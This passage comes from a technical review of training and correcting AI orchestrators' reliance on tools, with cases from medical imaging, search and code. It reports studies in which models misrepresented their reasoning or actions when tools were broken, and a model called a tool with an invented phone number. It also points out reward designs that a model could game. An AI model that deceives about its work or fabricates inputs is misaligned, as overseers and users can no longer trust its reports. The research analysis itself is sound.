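| Untrained orchestrator with both tools | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| MedRAX method with the same model and tools | 69.6% | 57.5% |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8% | 63.8% |

MedRAX is an earlier chest X-ray agent that combines tools without training the orchestrator.

The paper gives percentages but not the number of conflicts. The percentages are consistent with 26, 29 and 119 conflicts in the benchmark's three datasets, or 174 in total. These inferred counts reproduce every published figure except one baseline's total, which is off by one case. By these counts, TEA-CXA chose correctly in 111 conflicts and the untrained orchestrator in 94. Combined with the tools' overall scores, the counts also imply that Lingshu was right in 98 conflicts and MedGemma in 76.

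An orchestrator that had learned only that Lingshu is the better tool would therefore have been right in 98 conflicts. TEA-CXA was right in 13 more, out of a possible 76, because it distinguished between cases.

TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu, and at least nine of its right answers must have been on questions that both tools got wrong. Choosing better when the tools disagreed therefore explains only part of its lead. The orchestrator probably also became better at reading X-rays, since reinforcement learning without any tools raised the same model's accuracy from 52.4% to 62.8%.

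The evidence is also weak in OpenI, the dataset with 119 of the 174 conflicts, where TEA-CXA chose correctly in 67 and the MedRAX method in 66. In the two smaller datasets, TEA-CXA led the best baseline by three cases and by one. Across all 174 conflicts, the 95% interval around 63.8% runs from about 57% to 71%. The 17-case lead over the untrained orchestrator would be statistically significant only if exactly one of the two systems was right in fewer than about 75 conflicts, and the paper doesn't report that number.

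The X-ray case described earlier, in which the untrained orchestrator followed Lingshu's detailed but wrong analysis, comes from this comparison. Huai and colleagues cite it as evidence that TEA-CXA learned how reliable each tool is instead of judging by appearances. The 13 extra conflicts are stronger evidence for this than the single case, but the model could also have decided between the tools by examining the image itself.

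People contribute to this reward only through the answer key, which had to cover about 412 training questions per run. Having them judge attempts during training would be expensive. Training lasted 100 steps with 80 items per step, so a run would produce 64,000 attempts if each item was a question with eight attempts. Judging each attempt once would cost about $3,800 at the rate paid for the TicToc dataset, and much more if the judges had to be radiologists.

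### When every specialist is wrong

TEA-CXA treats all training questions alike, whereas *MMedAgent-RL* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how many of the specialists were right. In its system, which imitates a hospital, a "triage doctor" model looks at the image and question and picks a specialty, such as pathology for a tissue slide. Strong models playing that specialist then give three answers. A seven-billion-parameter "attending physician" model sees the image, the question and the three answers, and makes the final decision.

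A case is easy if all the specialists are right, medium if they are split, and hard if all are wrong. The attending physician trains on the easy cases first, then the medium ones, then the hard ones. An attempt earns 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for the correct format. Training also adds a bonus for keeping several possible answers open:

bonus = γ × H, with H = −Σ p log p.

H is the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. If a model gives one option 99% and another 1%, H is 0.06, and if it gives them 80% and 20%, H is 0.50. The multiplier γ is close to zero for easy cases, moderate for medium ones and much larger for hard ones.

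The bonus addresses the problem of identical attempts. A model that has learned to copy the specialists will give the same wrong answer in every attempt at a hard case. If the right option has a probability of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight attempts will include it, compared with 83% if the probability is 20%.

The table shows the system's accuracy after each stage of training. The last two benchmarks were not part of the training data.

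| Training completed | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | OmniMedVQA | MMMU (medicine) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 65.5% | 57.9% | 50.2% | 59.3% |
| Easy | 64.7% | 69.3% | 68.2% | 58.0% | 65.1% |
| Easy and medium | 69.4% | 76.9% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 71.5% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% |

The medium cases brought the largest average gain, which makes sense because they contain both right and wrong specialist answers, so the model is rewarded for telling them apart. The hard cases added less than 2 points on average and slightly lowered accuracy on SLAKE. But each stage also gave the model more training, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the cases. A better comparison would be to train another copy of the model on the same cases in random order for the same number of steps.

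In the final stage, every hard case rewards the model for rejecting what all the specialists agree on, so on a yes-or-no question it could succeed by giving the opposite answer. A set of preference pairs in which the tool is always wrong has the same weakness. Average accuracy still rose, so this didn't do serious damage overall. One possible reason is that Xia and colleagues made the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times stronger between the first stage and the last.

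The full system averaged 73.3% on the three benchmarks it trained for, compared with 62.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone and 68.6% for GPT-4o alone. This comparison is limited because the full system consults strong proprietary models, which the single-model baselines cannot do. The system performed best with OpenAI's o3 as the specialist, but the main comparison doesn't include a score for o3 alone, so it is unclear how much better the trained system is than always copying o3's answer.

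People enter through the benchmarks' answer keys, which serve both to sort the cases and to score the attempts.

### Adding user preferences and cost

A correct answer may still be unsatisfactory if it cost too much or sent private data to an outside company. Su and colleagues include these concerns in ToolOrchestra's reward, which for each attempt is

R = P · M if the attempt solves the task, and 0 otherwise.

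M lists the number of calls to each tool, whether the attempt was correct, its cost and its duration. The training code rescales each measurement to run from 0 to 1 across the attempts at the same task, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the fastest gets 1 for duration. P lists a weight between 0 and 1 for each measurement, which expresses what the user wants. The dot means multiplying each measurement by its weight and adding up the results.

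In the paper's example, an employee has confidential information on a company server and wants to avoid outside services. P gives a weight of 1 to local search and to two open models that the company can run itself. Everything else gets 0, including accuracy, cost and time. Suppose the orchestrator makes three attempts:

| Attempt | Solved | Local search, rescaled | Open model, rescaled | Reward |
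|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two local searches and one call to an open model | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| One call to o3 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four local searches | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reward favours the attempt that respects the user's wishes, and using a preferred tool adds nothing to the score if the final answer is wrong. However, the right answer from o3 scores no better than the failed attempt. Extra calls to a preferred tool also raise the score of a successful attempt, so one with four local searches would outscore one with two, even if two were enough.

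The rescaling also removes information about how much money a cheaper model saves. Suppose accuracy and cost both have a weight of 1, and some attempts at the task fail. The most expensive correct attempt then scores 1 and the cheapest scores 2. If GPT-5 is right 90% of the time and a cheaper model is right 50% of the time, their average rewards are 0.9 and 1.0. The orchestrator would learn to use the cheaper model, whether that saves a dollar or a tenth of a cent. With a cost weight of 0.1, the averages would be 0.9 and 0.55, and it would learn to call GPT-5. A developer who wants the orchestrator to use a check exactly when it is worth the price should subtract the check's actual cost from the reward, measured in the same units as the loss from a wrong answer.

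Training clearly improved the model's use of its tools. The fairest comparison is with the starting model, Qwen3-8B, given the same tools and only a prompt.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B with a prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| FRAMES (questions that combine several articles) | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| τ²-Bench (tasks in conversation with a user) | 72.3% | 80.2% |
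| Average cost per task | 27.6 cents | 9.2 cents |
| Calls to GPT-5 per task | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The cost figure averages the first two benchmarks. These results show that the model learned when it didn't need the most expensive tool, but they don't separately measure whether it became better at rejecting wrong answers from the tools it called.

One language model wrote the preference statements and their weights, and another checked that they matched. Despite the name, none of the preference data came from users. A developer could collect the statements and weights from real users instead. But a user's preference for a tool reflects concerns such as privacy and price, and is not evidence that the tool's answers are right.

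### Rewarding honest confidence

An outcome reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Xuan and colleagues, whose pilot study found that a small model trained with search was very confident in its wrong answers, tested rewards that also depend on confidence. In their Calibration Agentic RL framework, the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its final answer. One version of the reward is

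R = c − λ(q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If a model has a probability p of being right, it earns the most on average by stating q = p.

With λ at 1, this reward barely encourages the model to attempt difficult questions. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right scores p² on average. At p = 0.1, that is 0.01, whereas an outcome reward would average 0.1 for the same attempt. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, only slightly less than the honest attempt. Xuan and colleagues also point out that a right answer with zero confidence scores 0 too.

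They therefore designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: R = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: R = −β₂q²

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the stated confidence affects the reward in each case. They must be equal for the model to earn the most, on average, by stating its actual chance of being right. If β₂ were twice β₁, a model that was right 60% of the time would earn the most by stating a confidence of 43%.

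The table shows two of the tests, in which models answered factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model, questions and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
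|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions** | | | |
| Outcome only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA-verified** | | | |
| Outcome only | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 40.5% | 0.177 | 0.798 |
| Separated | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |

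The Brier reward with λ at 1 produced the best calibration but nearly halved accuracy in both tests. This calibration may partly come from the model giving up on some questions, since a wrong answer with zero confidence counts as perfectly calibrated. On Natural Questions, however, the same reward raised the larger model's accuracy from 61.1% to 65.2%.

The separated reward preserved accuracy and improved both confidence measures, but the smaller model's stated confidence was still off by 30 percentage points on Natural Questions. Calibration also improved when a model used a code interpreter for mathematics, but remained poor on hard problems. Calibration error on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell only from 0.692 to 0.573.

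This reward trains the model to judge its final answer, not the tool. The resulting confidence can still help it decide whether to run another check, but a model that gives 95% for every answer has little reason to run one. *Learning When to Collaborate* (2026) trains a medical model to make a similar decision. The model gives an initial assessment and marks it as certain or uncertain. If the mark is uncertain, a panel of specialist agents joins the case. The accuracy part of the model's reward depends partly on the mark.

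As with TEA-CXA, people contribute to Xuan and colleagues' reward only through the answer keys.

### Rewarding useful evidence

The rewards described so far all depend mainly on the final answer, so they give little information about which tool calls helped. Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward the steps before the answer. They trained an eight-billion-parameter vision model to answer questions about images by searching for text and images. For each training question, they prepared a list of the evidence needed. Each item consists of a goal, a suitable tool and the information the model should take from the result.

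The evidence part of the reward is

R = [0.7 × facts obtained + 0.3 × goals pursued − 0.3 × off-target calls − 0.1 × repeated calls] / N,

where N is the number of items on the list. "Facts obtained" counts the items whose information appears in the model's reasoning after a call. Half of R is added to the usual rewards for a right answer and correct format.

In one real case, the question was when the game in a picture would come out on Nintendo Switch, and the necessary fact was the release date. The fully trained model found it with one search. A version trained without two parts of the reward also found the date with its first search, but made eight more searches before giving the same answer. With N = 1, the single search earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The eight extra searches lower this to 0.2 if they count as repeats. The stricter accounting in the paper's appendix treats a call made after its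 goal is complete as off-target, which would lower the score to −1.4.

The penalty for repeating a search is small enough to allow a useful retry. If an earlier search failed to return the necessary fact, trying again subtracts 0.1 from the reward and may add 0.7, so it is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in seven. The model would also have a reason to search again rather than trust a wrong result, because copying a wrong date, for example, would earn no credit for obtaining a fact. Long and colleagues did not plant wrong results to test whether the model would do this.

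The table compares three rewards across seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 69.6% | 3.11 |
| Final answer and goals pursued | 55.5% | 5.36 |
| Final answer and full evidence reward | 69.7% | 1.55 |

The full reward halved the number of calls compared with rewarding only the final answer, but it didn't make the model noticeably more accurate. Even that reduction is uncertain, because the answer-only version trained on about half as many examples. The version in the middle row was rewarded for requesting the right evidence but not for using it, and it wasn't penalized for repeated requests. During training, its tool reward rose while its reward for right answers collapsed.

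People do little of the work in this method. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the evidence lists from the trained model's early attempts, and another model judged each step during training. Human reviewers checked 100 of the judge's decisions about answers and tool calls and agreed with 97% of them. Experts could write the lists instead, which would cost about as much as marking each step of a transcript.

In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a more direct role by having them review the diagnostic checklist that the orchestrator follows. The orchestrator writes reports on chest CT scans. It starts with a draft from CT-Chat, a vision model, and checks it with ten tools while working through the checklist. Part of the reward is for making tool calls in a coherent sequence. Without this part, the orchestrator stopped following the checklist. When this part applied from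 the start of training, the orchestrator explored fewer ways of using the tools and wrote worse reports, so the team introduced it later.

Reports from the trained RadAgent scored 5.8 points higher than CT-Chat's on one measure of how well reports identify diseases. When the prompt included a false hint about a disease, RadAgent kept an originally correct finding 83.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat. The comparison with CT-Chat doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because RadAgent also had the checklist and the other tools.

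### Training with disabled tools

A developer can also break the tools on purpose during training. OpenAI did this with GPT-5's reasoning model, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), because earlier models had invented information when a tool such as web browsing was unreliable. OpenAI gave the model tasks that required tools, disabled the tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. It used the same approach for coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, and for requests with important content missing.

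The table gives the share of responses classified as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

The improvement is large, but the two models differ in many ways, so this training may not explain all of it. The system card describes what earned the reward but not whether people or models judged the admissions. It also doesn't report how often the model gave up when its tools were working, the error that a reward for admitting failure could encourage.

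An error code is also easier to recognise than a wrong answer that looks right, as the *MemToC* results showed. GRPO barely changed how often the models trained by Yang and colleagues adopted plausible errors. Developers therefore shouldn't be very confident that a model trained with disabled tools will resist convincing errors.

Training a model on one kind of tool disturbance can help it a little with another. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used GRPO to train small models in tool environments with deliberate disturbances. Training on two kinds of disturbance raised accuracy on a third kind from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included the third kind. Developers who know how a tool tends to fail should therefore include those failures in training.

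*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk of teaching a model to give up too easily. It changes one condition in a recorded task so that the model should not make a tool call, for example by removing the necessary tool, hiding a value that only the user knows, or adding a result that completes the task. Where possible, each changed version is paired with one in which the model should make the call. A model that always made the call or always declined would fail on one version in each pair.

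They also add a training signal that works when all attempts at a case earn the same reward. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each word that the trained model wrote:

score = log(probability of the word given the actual case) − log(probability of the word given its partner).

For both probabilities, the frozen copy also sees an example of how to handle that version of the case. A positive score means the word fits the actual case better, and training makes such words more likely. Scoring each word can separate the good and bad parts of a single response. In an example from before training, a user asked to set up two-factor authentication but did not give a phone number. The model decided in its reasoning to ask for the number, but then called the tool with an invented one.

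The next table shows how often models invented tool use when they had no tool. "Outcome reward" is the reward for completing the task, and both kinds of training used the same cases.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.9% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

The outcome reward made this error more common in all three models, and adding the word scores brought it below the starting rate. But for Qwen3-8B, the choice of training cases may have mattered more than the word scores. A simpler form of GRPO, which scored a single step as right or wrong, produced an error rate of 63.3% with the original training data and 55.6% with the altered cases, about as low as the full method achieved. The rewards came from comparing the model's calls with recorded ones, without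 human judges, so a developer with a log of successful tool use could build similar cases by removing a tool or a result.

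## Correcting reliance after training and when tools change

Retraining an orchestrator takes labelled cases and computing power, and developers who rent a model from another company often cannot change its weights. Several methods can correct an orchestrator's reliance on tools without changing its weights. The easiest adds a sentence to the prompt, and the most demanding alters the model's internal activity while it generates text.

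### Adding an instruction

Yang and colleagues gave six models one of three extra instructions and repeated their tests with planted errors. The "Compare" instruction was to weigh each tool return against the model's own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" was to check a conflicting return with further tool calls, and "Disclose" was to report any conflict and explain the basis for the answer. The table shows accuracy when the returns were correct and the adoption rate when they were plausible but wrong. The scores are based on known answers and planted errors, not live human ratings.

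| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

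"Verify" is the safest default. It cut adoption of wrong code output from 40.2% to 30.4% and did not lower average accuracy for any tool when the tool was correct. "Compare" reduced adoption of wrong search results further, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. Even if every wrong answer it prevented became a right one, "Compare" would beat no instruction only if the search tool were wrong on more than 30% of questions, and it would beat "Verify" only if the tool were wrong on more than 58%. "Compare" did not lower accuracy when code output was correct, probably because the models had better knowledge to compare it with. Without tools, the six models solved 86% of the arithmetic problems but only 53% of the search questions.

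"Disclose" had the least effect on adoption, but its main purpose is to warn users, and adoption rates don't show whether they received more warnings.

The test may understate how much verification helps. The researchers altered the results throughout each run, so repeating a search or rerunning code also gave a wrong result. With code, a model could still expose the fault by running a sum whose answer it already knew, such as 2 + 2. In ordinary use, a second source will often contain different errors, so the instruction should help models catch more of them. Even with the best instruction for each tool, though, models in the test adopted between 29% and 68% of the wrong results.

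### Labelling a tool's reliability

A tool's provider can attach a reliability label to each result. Models mostly ignored these labels when the prompt didn't mention them, so Yang and colleagues also told the six models to consider them. A "low" label then reduced average adoption of wrong search answers from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" label left it at 74.9%. All six models adopted wrong answers less often with "low" than with "high". Numeric labels made less difference, with adoption at 71.5% for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% for 0.95.

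The fall from 75.4% probably overstates the effect of the labels. GPT-OSS-20B adopted 81.4% of wrong answers without a label and between 66.8% and 74.6% with each label, including "high" and 0.95. In the training experiments, the same untrained model adopted only 68.8% without a label, so a difference in the test setup may explain most of the model's drop. Across the other five models, "low" reduced adoption by 3.3 points. If the same difference in setup affected the tests of extra instructions, it could account for about 2 points of their effect on search.

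The researchers attached labels only to wrong results, so the harm from a "low" label on a correct result is unknown. In the worked example, labels would help only if they differed by question type, with "high" on type A and "low" on type B.

More exact information doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Chu and Huang gave seven models the exact probability of every state a partner could be in, in 24 of their scenarios about unreliable partners, and scored the models' choices against calculated best actions. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Qwen3.8 27B completed 20 scenarios without an error, up from 12, but most of the decisions it corrected had first failed because its response was unusable, and only two had been wrong choices. A developer who adds reliability figures to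 a prompt should therefore count the decisions that get worse as well as those that improve.

### Using the model's confidence in its own code

Xu and colleagues, whose audit found models ignoring correct code output, designed a correction called Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration. They assume that a model writes code more confidently when the reasoning behind the code is sound. The correction works while the model is answering, so it needs no training.

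Software watches the model's output and pauses it when the model has written a program and is waiting for the result. It then calculates

C = (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(1/n).

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the program, and mᵢ is the probability of the most likely token at position i. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a first-person remark into the model's reasoning, saying roughly that it is very confident in the code and should believe the result. If C is lower, the remark expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or rethinking the argument. The model then continues from that remark.

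C is a geometric mean, which falls more sharply than an ordinary average when a few values are low. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, 48 with a top probability of 0.99 and two with 0.40. The ordinary average is 0.966, which would pass, but C is 0.955, so the model reconsiders. If only one token were at 0.40, C would be 0.972 and the model would accept the result. Two such tokens in a 100-token program also give 0.972, so uncertain tokens are easier to miss in a long program.

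The team tested eight models on five sets of problems with answer keys. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, but the gains were uneven across the sets. The largest gain, for ReTool-32B, came mainly from the two smallest sets, where the model solved the equivalent of four more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. For the four models with seven billion parameters, one set, Minerva, accounted for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain.

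The improvement does not seem to have come simply from telling models to trust their code more. Accuracy fell significantly when the threshold was so low that the models were encouraged every time, and also when it was so high that they never were. Results were similar for any threshold between 0.93 and 0.98, so a developer would not need to tune it finely.

However, the method scores the orchestrator's program, not the tool. This suits a code executor that runs programs faithfully, because a wrong result then usually comes from a wrong program. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, the program was usually right but the researchers altered its output, so the method would have encouraged a confident model to believe a false number.

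The method also doesn't carry over directly to a vision tool. In the X-ray case, the orchestrator's call to Lingshu only has to name the image and repeat the question, so nearly every token would be predictable and C would be high whether Lingshu's answer was right or wrong. A developer could use the vision tool's own confidence instead, but would have to check it against X-rays with known answers and find a new threshold for each tool. Xu and colleagues have not yet extended the method to search engines either.

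### Letting a separate rule choose

A developer can also have a small program choose the source instead of the orchestrator. Wang and Vemuri tried this with their agents that copied a graph network's predictions about the subjects of research papers. Their program, called a selection gate, looked at the linked papers whose subjects were already known. If more than 40% of them had the same subject, it used the answer from an agent with a simpler tool that lists those subjects. Otherwise, it used the answer from the agent with the network. They scored the answers against the papers' known subjects.

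| Linked papers with the same subject as the paper | Agent with network | With the gate | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 18% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 41% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| All papers | 48.1% | 47.5% | 65.6% |

The gate recovered about half of the possible gain in the top group but lost accuracy in the others, so it had no net benefit. One likely reason is that it could measure only whether the linked papers agreed with one another. A statistics paper that cites mostly machine learning papers would pass this test, and the gate would then favour the wrong subject.

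The overall result also depends on the mix of papers, and each group made up a third of this sample. If half of a developer's papers were in the top group and a quarter in each of the others, the gate would gain about 2.5 points. The developer would need to test this on several samples, because the first sample had suggested a 7-point gain that disappeared across five samples.

Wang and Vemuri trained a more elaborate rule on four common signals of uncertainty: how much the linked papers agree, the network's confidence, the number of links, and a measure of neighbour disagreement. It scored 49.6%, compared with 49.9% for the simple gate with a threshold tuned on other samples.

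They then estimated the best score that any rule could reach with these signals. For each paper, they found the 31 most similar papers in the other samples and used whichever source had done best on those. This scored 53.7%. A coarser method, which grouped papers by whether each signal was high or low, scored 50.8%. The perfect chooser beat the agent with the network by 17.5 points. The first method recovered about a third of that gap, and the coarser one about a sixth. When the researchers shuffled the signals among the papers, both methods fell to about 47%, which shows that the signals carry some information. On Wikipedia articles, the same methods recovered only 12% to 14% of the possible gain.

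This ceiling is only an estimate from 750 papers. The perfect chooser is also a demanding comparison, because it gets credit whenever any source is right, even by a lucky guess that no signal could predict. Still, the estimate suggests that a developer with only these signals should look for better information before building a more complicated gate.

### Reading and steering the model's internal activity

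The model's own internal activity may provide better information. Yang and colleagues used linear probes to tell correct code output from corrupted output, and the probes scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance.

The team then tried to use this difference to change what the models did, a technique called activation steering. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations after the first tool return in runs with corrupted output and subtracted the average from runs with correct output. This gave a direction, v. While the model was writing, they replaced its activations h with

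h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards the state that normally follows a corrupted result, and a larger α pushes it harder. Each model was evaluated on 100 new arithmetic problems with known answers.

Positive steering generally led the models to adopt fewer tool results, but the benefits varied by model. With α at 0.25, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong results, gave more right answers and kept its accuracy when the tool's output was correct. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer wrong results, but their accuracy did not improve to match. Both could solve more than 80% of such problems without a tool, so lack of ability does not explain this well. Steering may have disrupted their calculations as well as reducing their reliance on the tool. At the strongest positive setting, all three models lost accuracy even when the code output was correct.

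A probe might be more useful as an alarm that triggers another check, because this leaves the model's activity unchanged. False alarms would be the main difficulty. If a code executor is wrong once in 1,000 runs, and a probe catches every error but also flags 1% of correct results, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. That is acceptable if the check is another quick calculation, but not if a radiologist has to do it.

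The ceiling that Wang and Vemuri found is consistent with the near-perfect probes, because it applies only to four measurements taken from outside the model and doesn't limit what a model's activations might reveal. The errors were also very different. In the arithmetic test, the models could usually work out the right answer themselves, but the graph network's mistakes occur on papers that are hard to classify. A small model that doesn't know a paper's subject may have no internal sign that the network is wrong.

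A direct test would be to apply a probe to an agent that has just read the network's prediction, then measure how well the probe identifies errors on new papers. If the probe beat the four outside signals, developers could use it to build a better gate. If it didn't, the agent would probably need another source of evidence about the paper.

### When an update reverses the right habit

All of these corrections can fail if the tool changes. In the worked example, the orchestrator is right 75% of the time by itself, and it accepts the tool's answers on type A questions and overrides them on type B. Suppose an update makes the tool better on type B but worse on type A, and the orchestrator still treats its answers the same way.

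| Question type | Tool before update | Tool after update | Orchestrator with old habit | Orchestrator with new best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 95% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Type B | 60% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Overall | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 85% |

The tool's overall accuracy is unchanged, but the orchestrator's score falls from 85% to 67.5%, which is lower than its score with no tool. A developer who tested only the tool's overall accuracy would approve the update.

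Reliance on a tool is hardest to change when it is stored in the model's weights. A developer can change a label or a gate in minutes, but learned preferences remain until someone retrains the model. For example, an update to MedGemma or Lingshu could make TEA-CXA's learned preferences between them wrong.

This is a reason to train an orchestrator to read a written record of each tool's performance by question type. After a tool is updated, the developer would correct the record without changing the orchestrator's weights. Current models would probably need training for this, given how little reliability labels affected them. The developer should vary the records during training so that the model doesn't memorise one tool's strengths.

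### Swapped specialists and new tools

Xia and colleagues compared teams of specialists in MMedAgent-RL, the medical system in which a trained "attending physician" model makes the final decision. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks with answer keys.

| Specialists consulted | Full system | Same specialist model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of GPT-4o | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| One copy of GPT-4o | 62.9% | 68.8% |
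| Three copies of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 65.8% | 64.9% |
| One copy of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 62.1% | 64.9% |

The system did slightly better than the specialist alone when it had three copies of either specialist, but worse when it had only one. Copying GPT-4o's answer every time would have scored about 6 points higher than letting the attending physician decide. The attending physician may have learned to weigh three opinions but not to handle one well. However, it is unclear from the paper's account of this comparison whether the researchers retrained the model for each team. If they did, the results show which teams work well together but provide little evidence about swapping a specialist after training.

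The same paper gives some evidence that the training transfers to new questions. On 200 cases from a benchmark outside the training data, chosen because every specialist was wrong, the model answered correctly 23.0% of the time after training, compared with 3.5% before. It was better at rejecting shared errors, but the test can't show how often it would also reject correct specialist answers, because the set contained none.

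Long and colleagues trained a vision model to search for text and images, then gave it a new tool for zooming in on part of a picture, with no further training. Accuracy on visual questions rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, and calls per question fell from 1.68 to 1.29. Much of the accuracy gain may only have reversed a loss, because the model they started from scored 81.4% on the same benchmarks without tools.

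The model evidently learned when a new tool was useful. A zoom tool only enlarges the picture, though, so its output contains no diagnosis or other claim that could be false. The result is therefore evidence that a model can transfer what it learned about when to call a tool, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of when to distrust a tool's output.

### Updating trust from experience

Old evidence about a tool still has some value after an update. A scenario in the October 2026 benchmark by Chu and Huang shows how much. A model must complete three jobs, the first and last in area X and the second in area Y. For each job it can rely on a partner or pay for a backup that always succeeds. In each area, the partner has a 70% chance of being in a good state, where it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time.

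If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is in the good state for X rises to

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.875.

A software update then affects X. There is a 40% chance that it resets the partner's state, with good and bad equally likely, and a 60% chance that it changes nothing. The new probability of a good state is

0.60 × 0.875 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.725.

The partner therefore has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. A failure would lose 12 units, so relying on the partner has an expected loss of 3.18. Using the backup loses 3.5, so the model should still rely on the partner. If the first job had failed, the expected loss from relying on the partner would be 5.88, and the backup would be better.

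Discarding the old record would lead to the wrong choice here, because without knowing how the first job went, the model would expect a loss of 3.94 and choose the backup. Trusting the record completely would also be a mistake if the update were more disruptive. If the chance of a reset exceeds 52%, the backup is the better choice even after a success. The partner's result on the second job doesn't affect any of these choices, because success in Y is not evidence about X.

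Most of the seven models responded to evidence in the right direction but did not always choose the right action. The researchers wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner, or in how that evidence arose, and calculated when the best action changed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action in both histories in only 31. In one pair, it should have kept the ordinary contract after a partner's success and moved to a performance contract after a failure. Instead, it chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guarantee after the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 pairs right, so current models can do this well when the prompt states all the rules and costs.

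Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more but revealed how reliable a partner was. In one, following a single adviser cost 1.860 units at first, compared with 1.837 for reserving the routes of two advisers. But following one revealed whether that adviser was right, while reserving both revealed only whether at least one route had worked, so following one reduced the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the lower initial cost in all 15 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 in 14, while Sol never did. Developers likewise can't tell which tool was right from a log that keeps only the orchestrator's final answer, so they should store every tool's answer separately.

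### A retesting routine

These results suggest when a developer should test an orchestrator's reliance again:

- The provider releases a new version of a tool, or the developer changes its settings.
- The developer changes the orchestrator's model or prompt, since the best rule depends on how accurate the orchestrator is too.
- The cases change, for example because a hospital installs a new scanner.
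- The orchestrator and the tool start to disagree more or less often on one type of question.
- A fixed period has passed. Chu and Huang note that commercial AI services can change without an announcement.

A developer can track how often the orchestrator and the tool disagree without human labels. In the worked example, the update would raise disagreement on type A questions from 27.5% to 45% and lower it on type B questions from 45% to 27.5%. The overall rate would stay at 36.25%, so the developer has to track each type separately. About 55 type A questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Disagreement can also fall because a new version of the tool has started to make the same mistakes as the orchestrator, so a fall doesn't always mean the tool has improved.

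When one of these triggers occurs, the developer can work through five steps:

1. Run the updated tool on a stored set of questions with known answers, sorted by type. An expert's answer to an X-ray question remains valid when the tool changes, so most labels can serve again. The developer should replace some questions regularly in case the tool's provider has trained on them.
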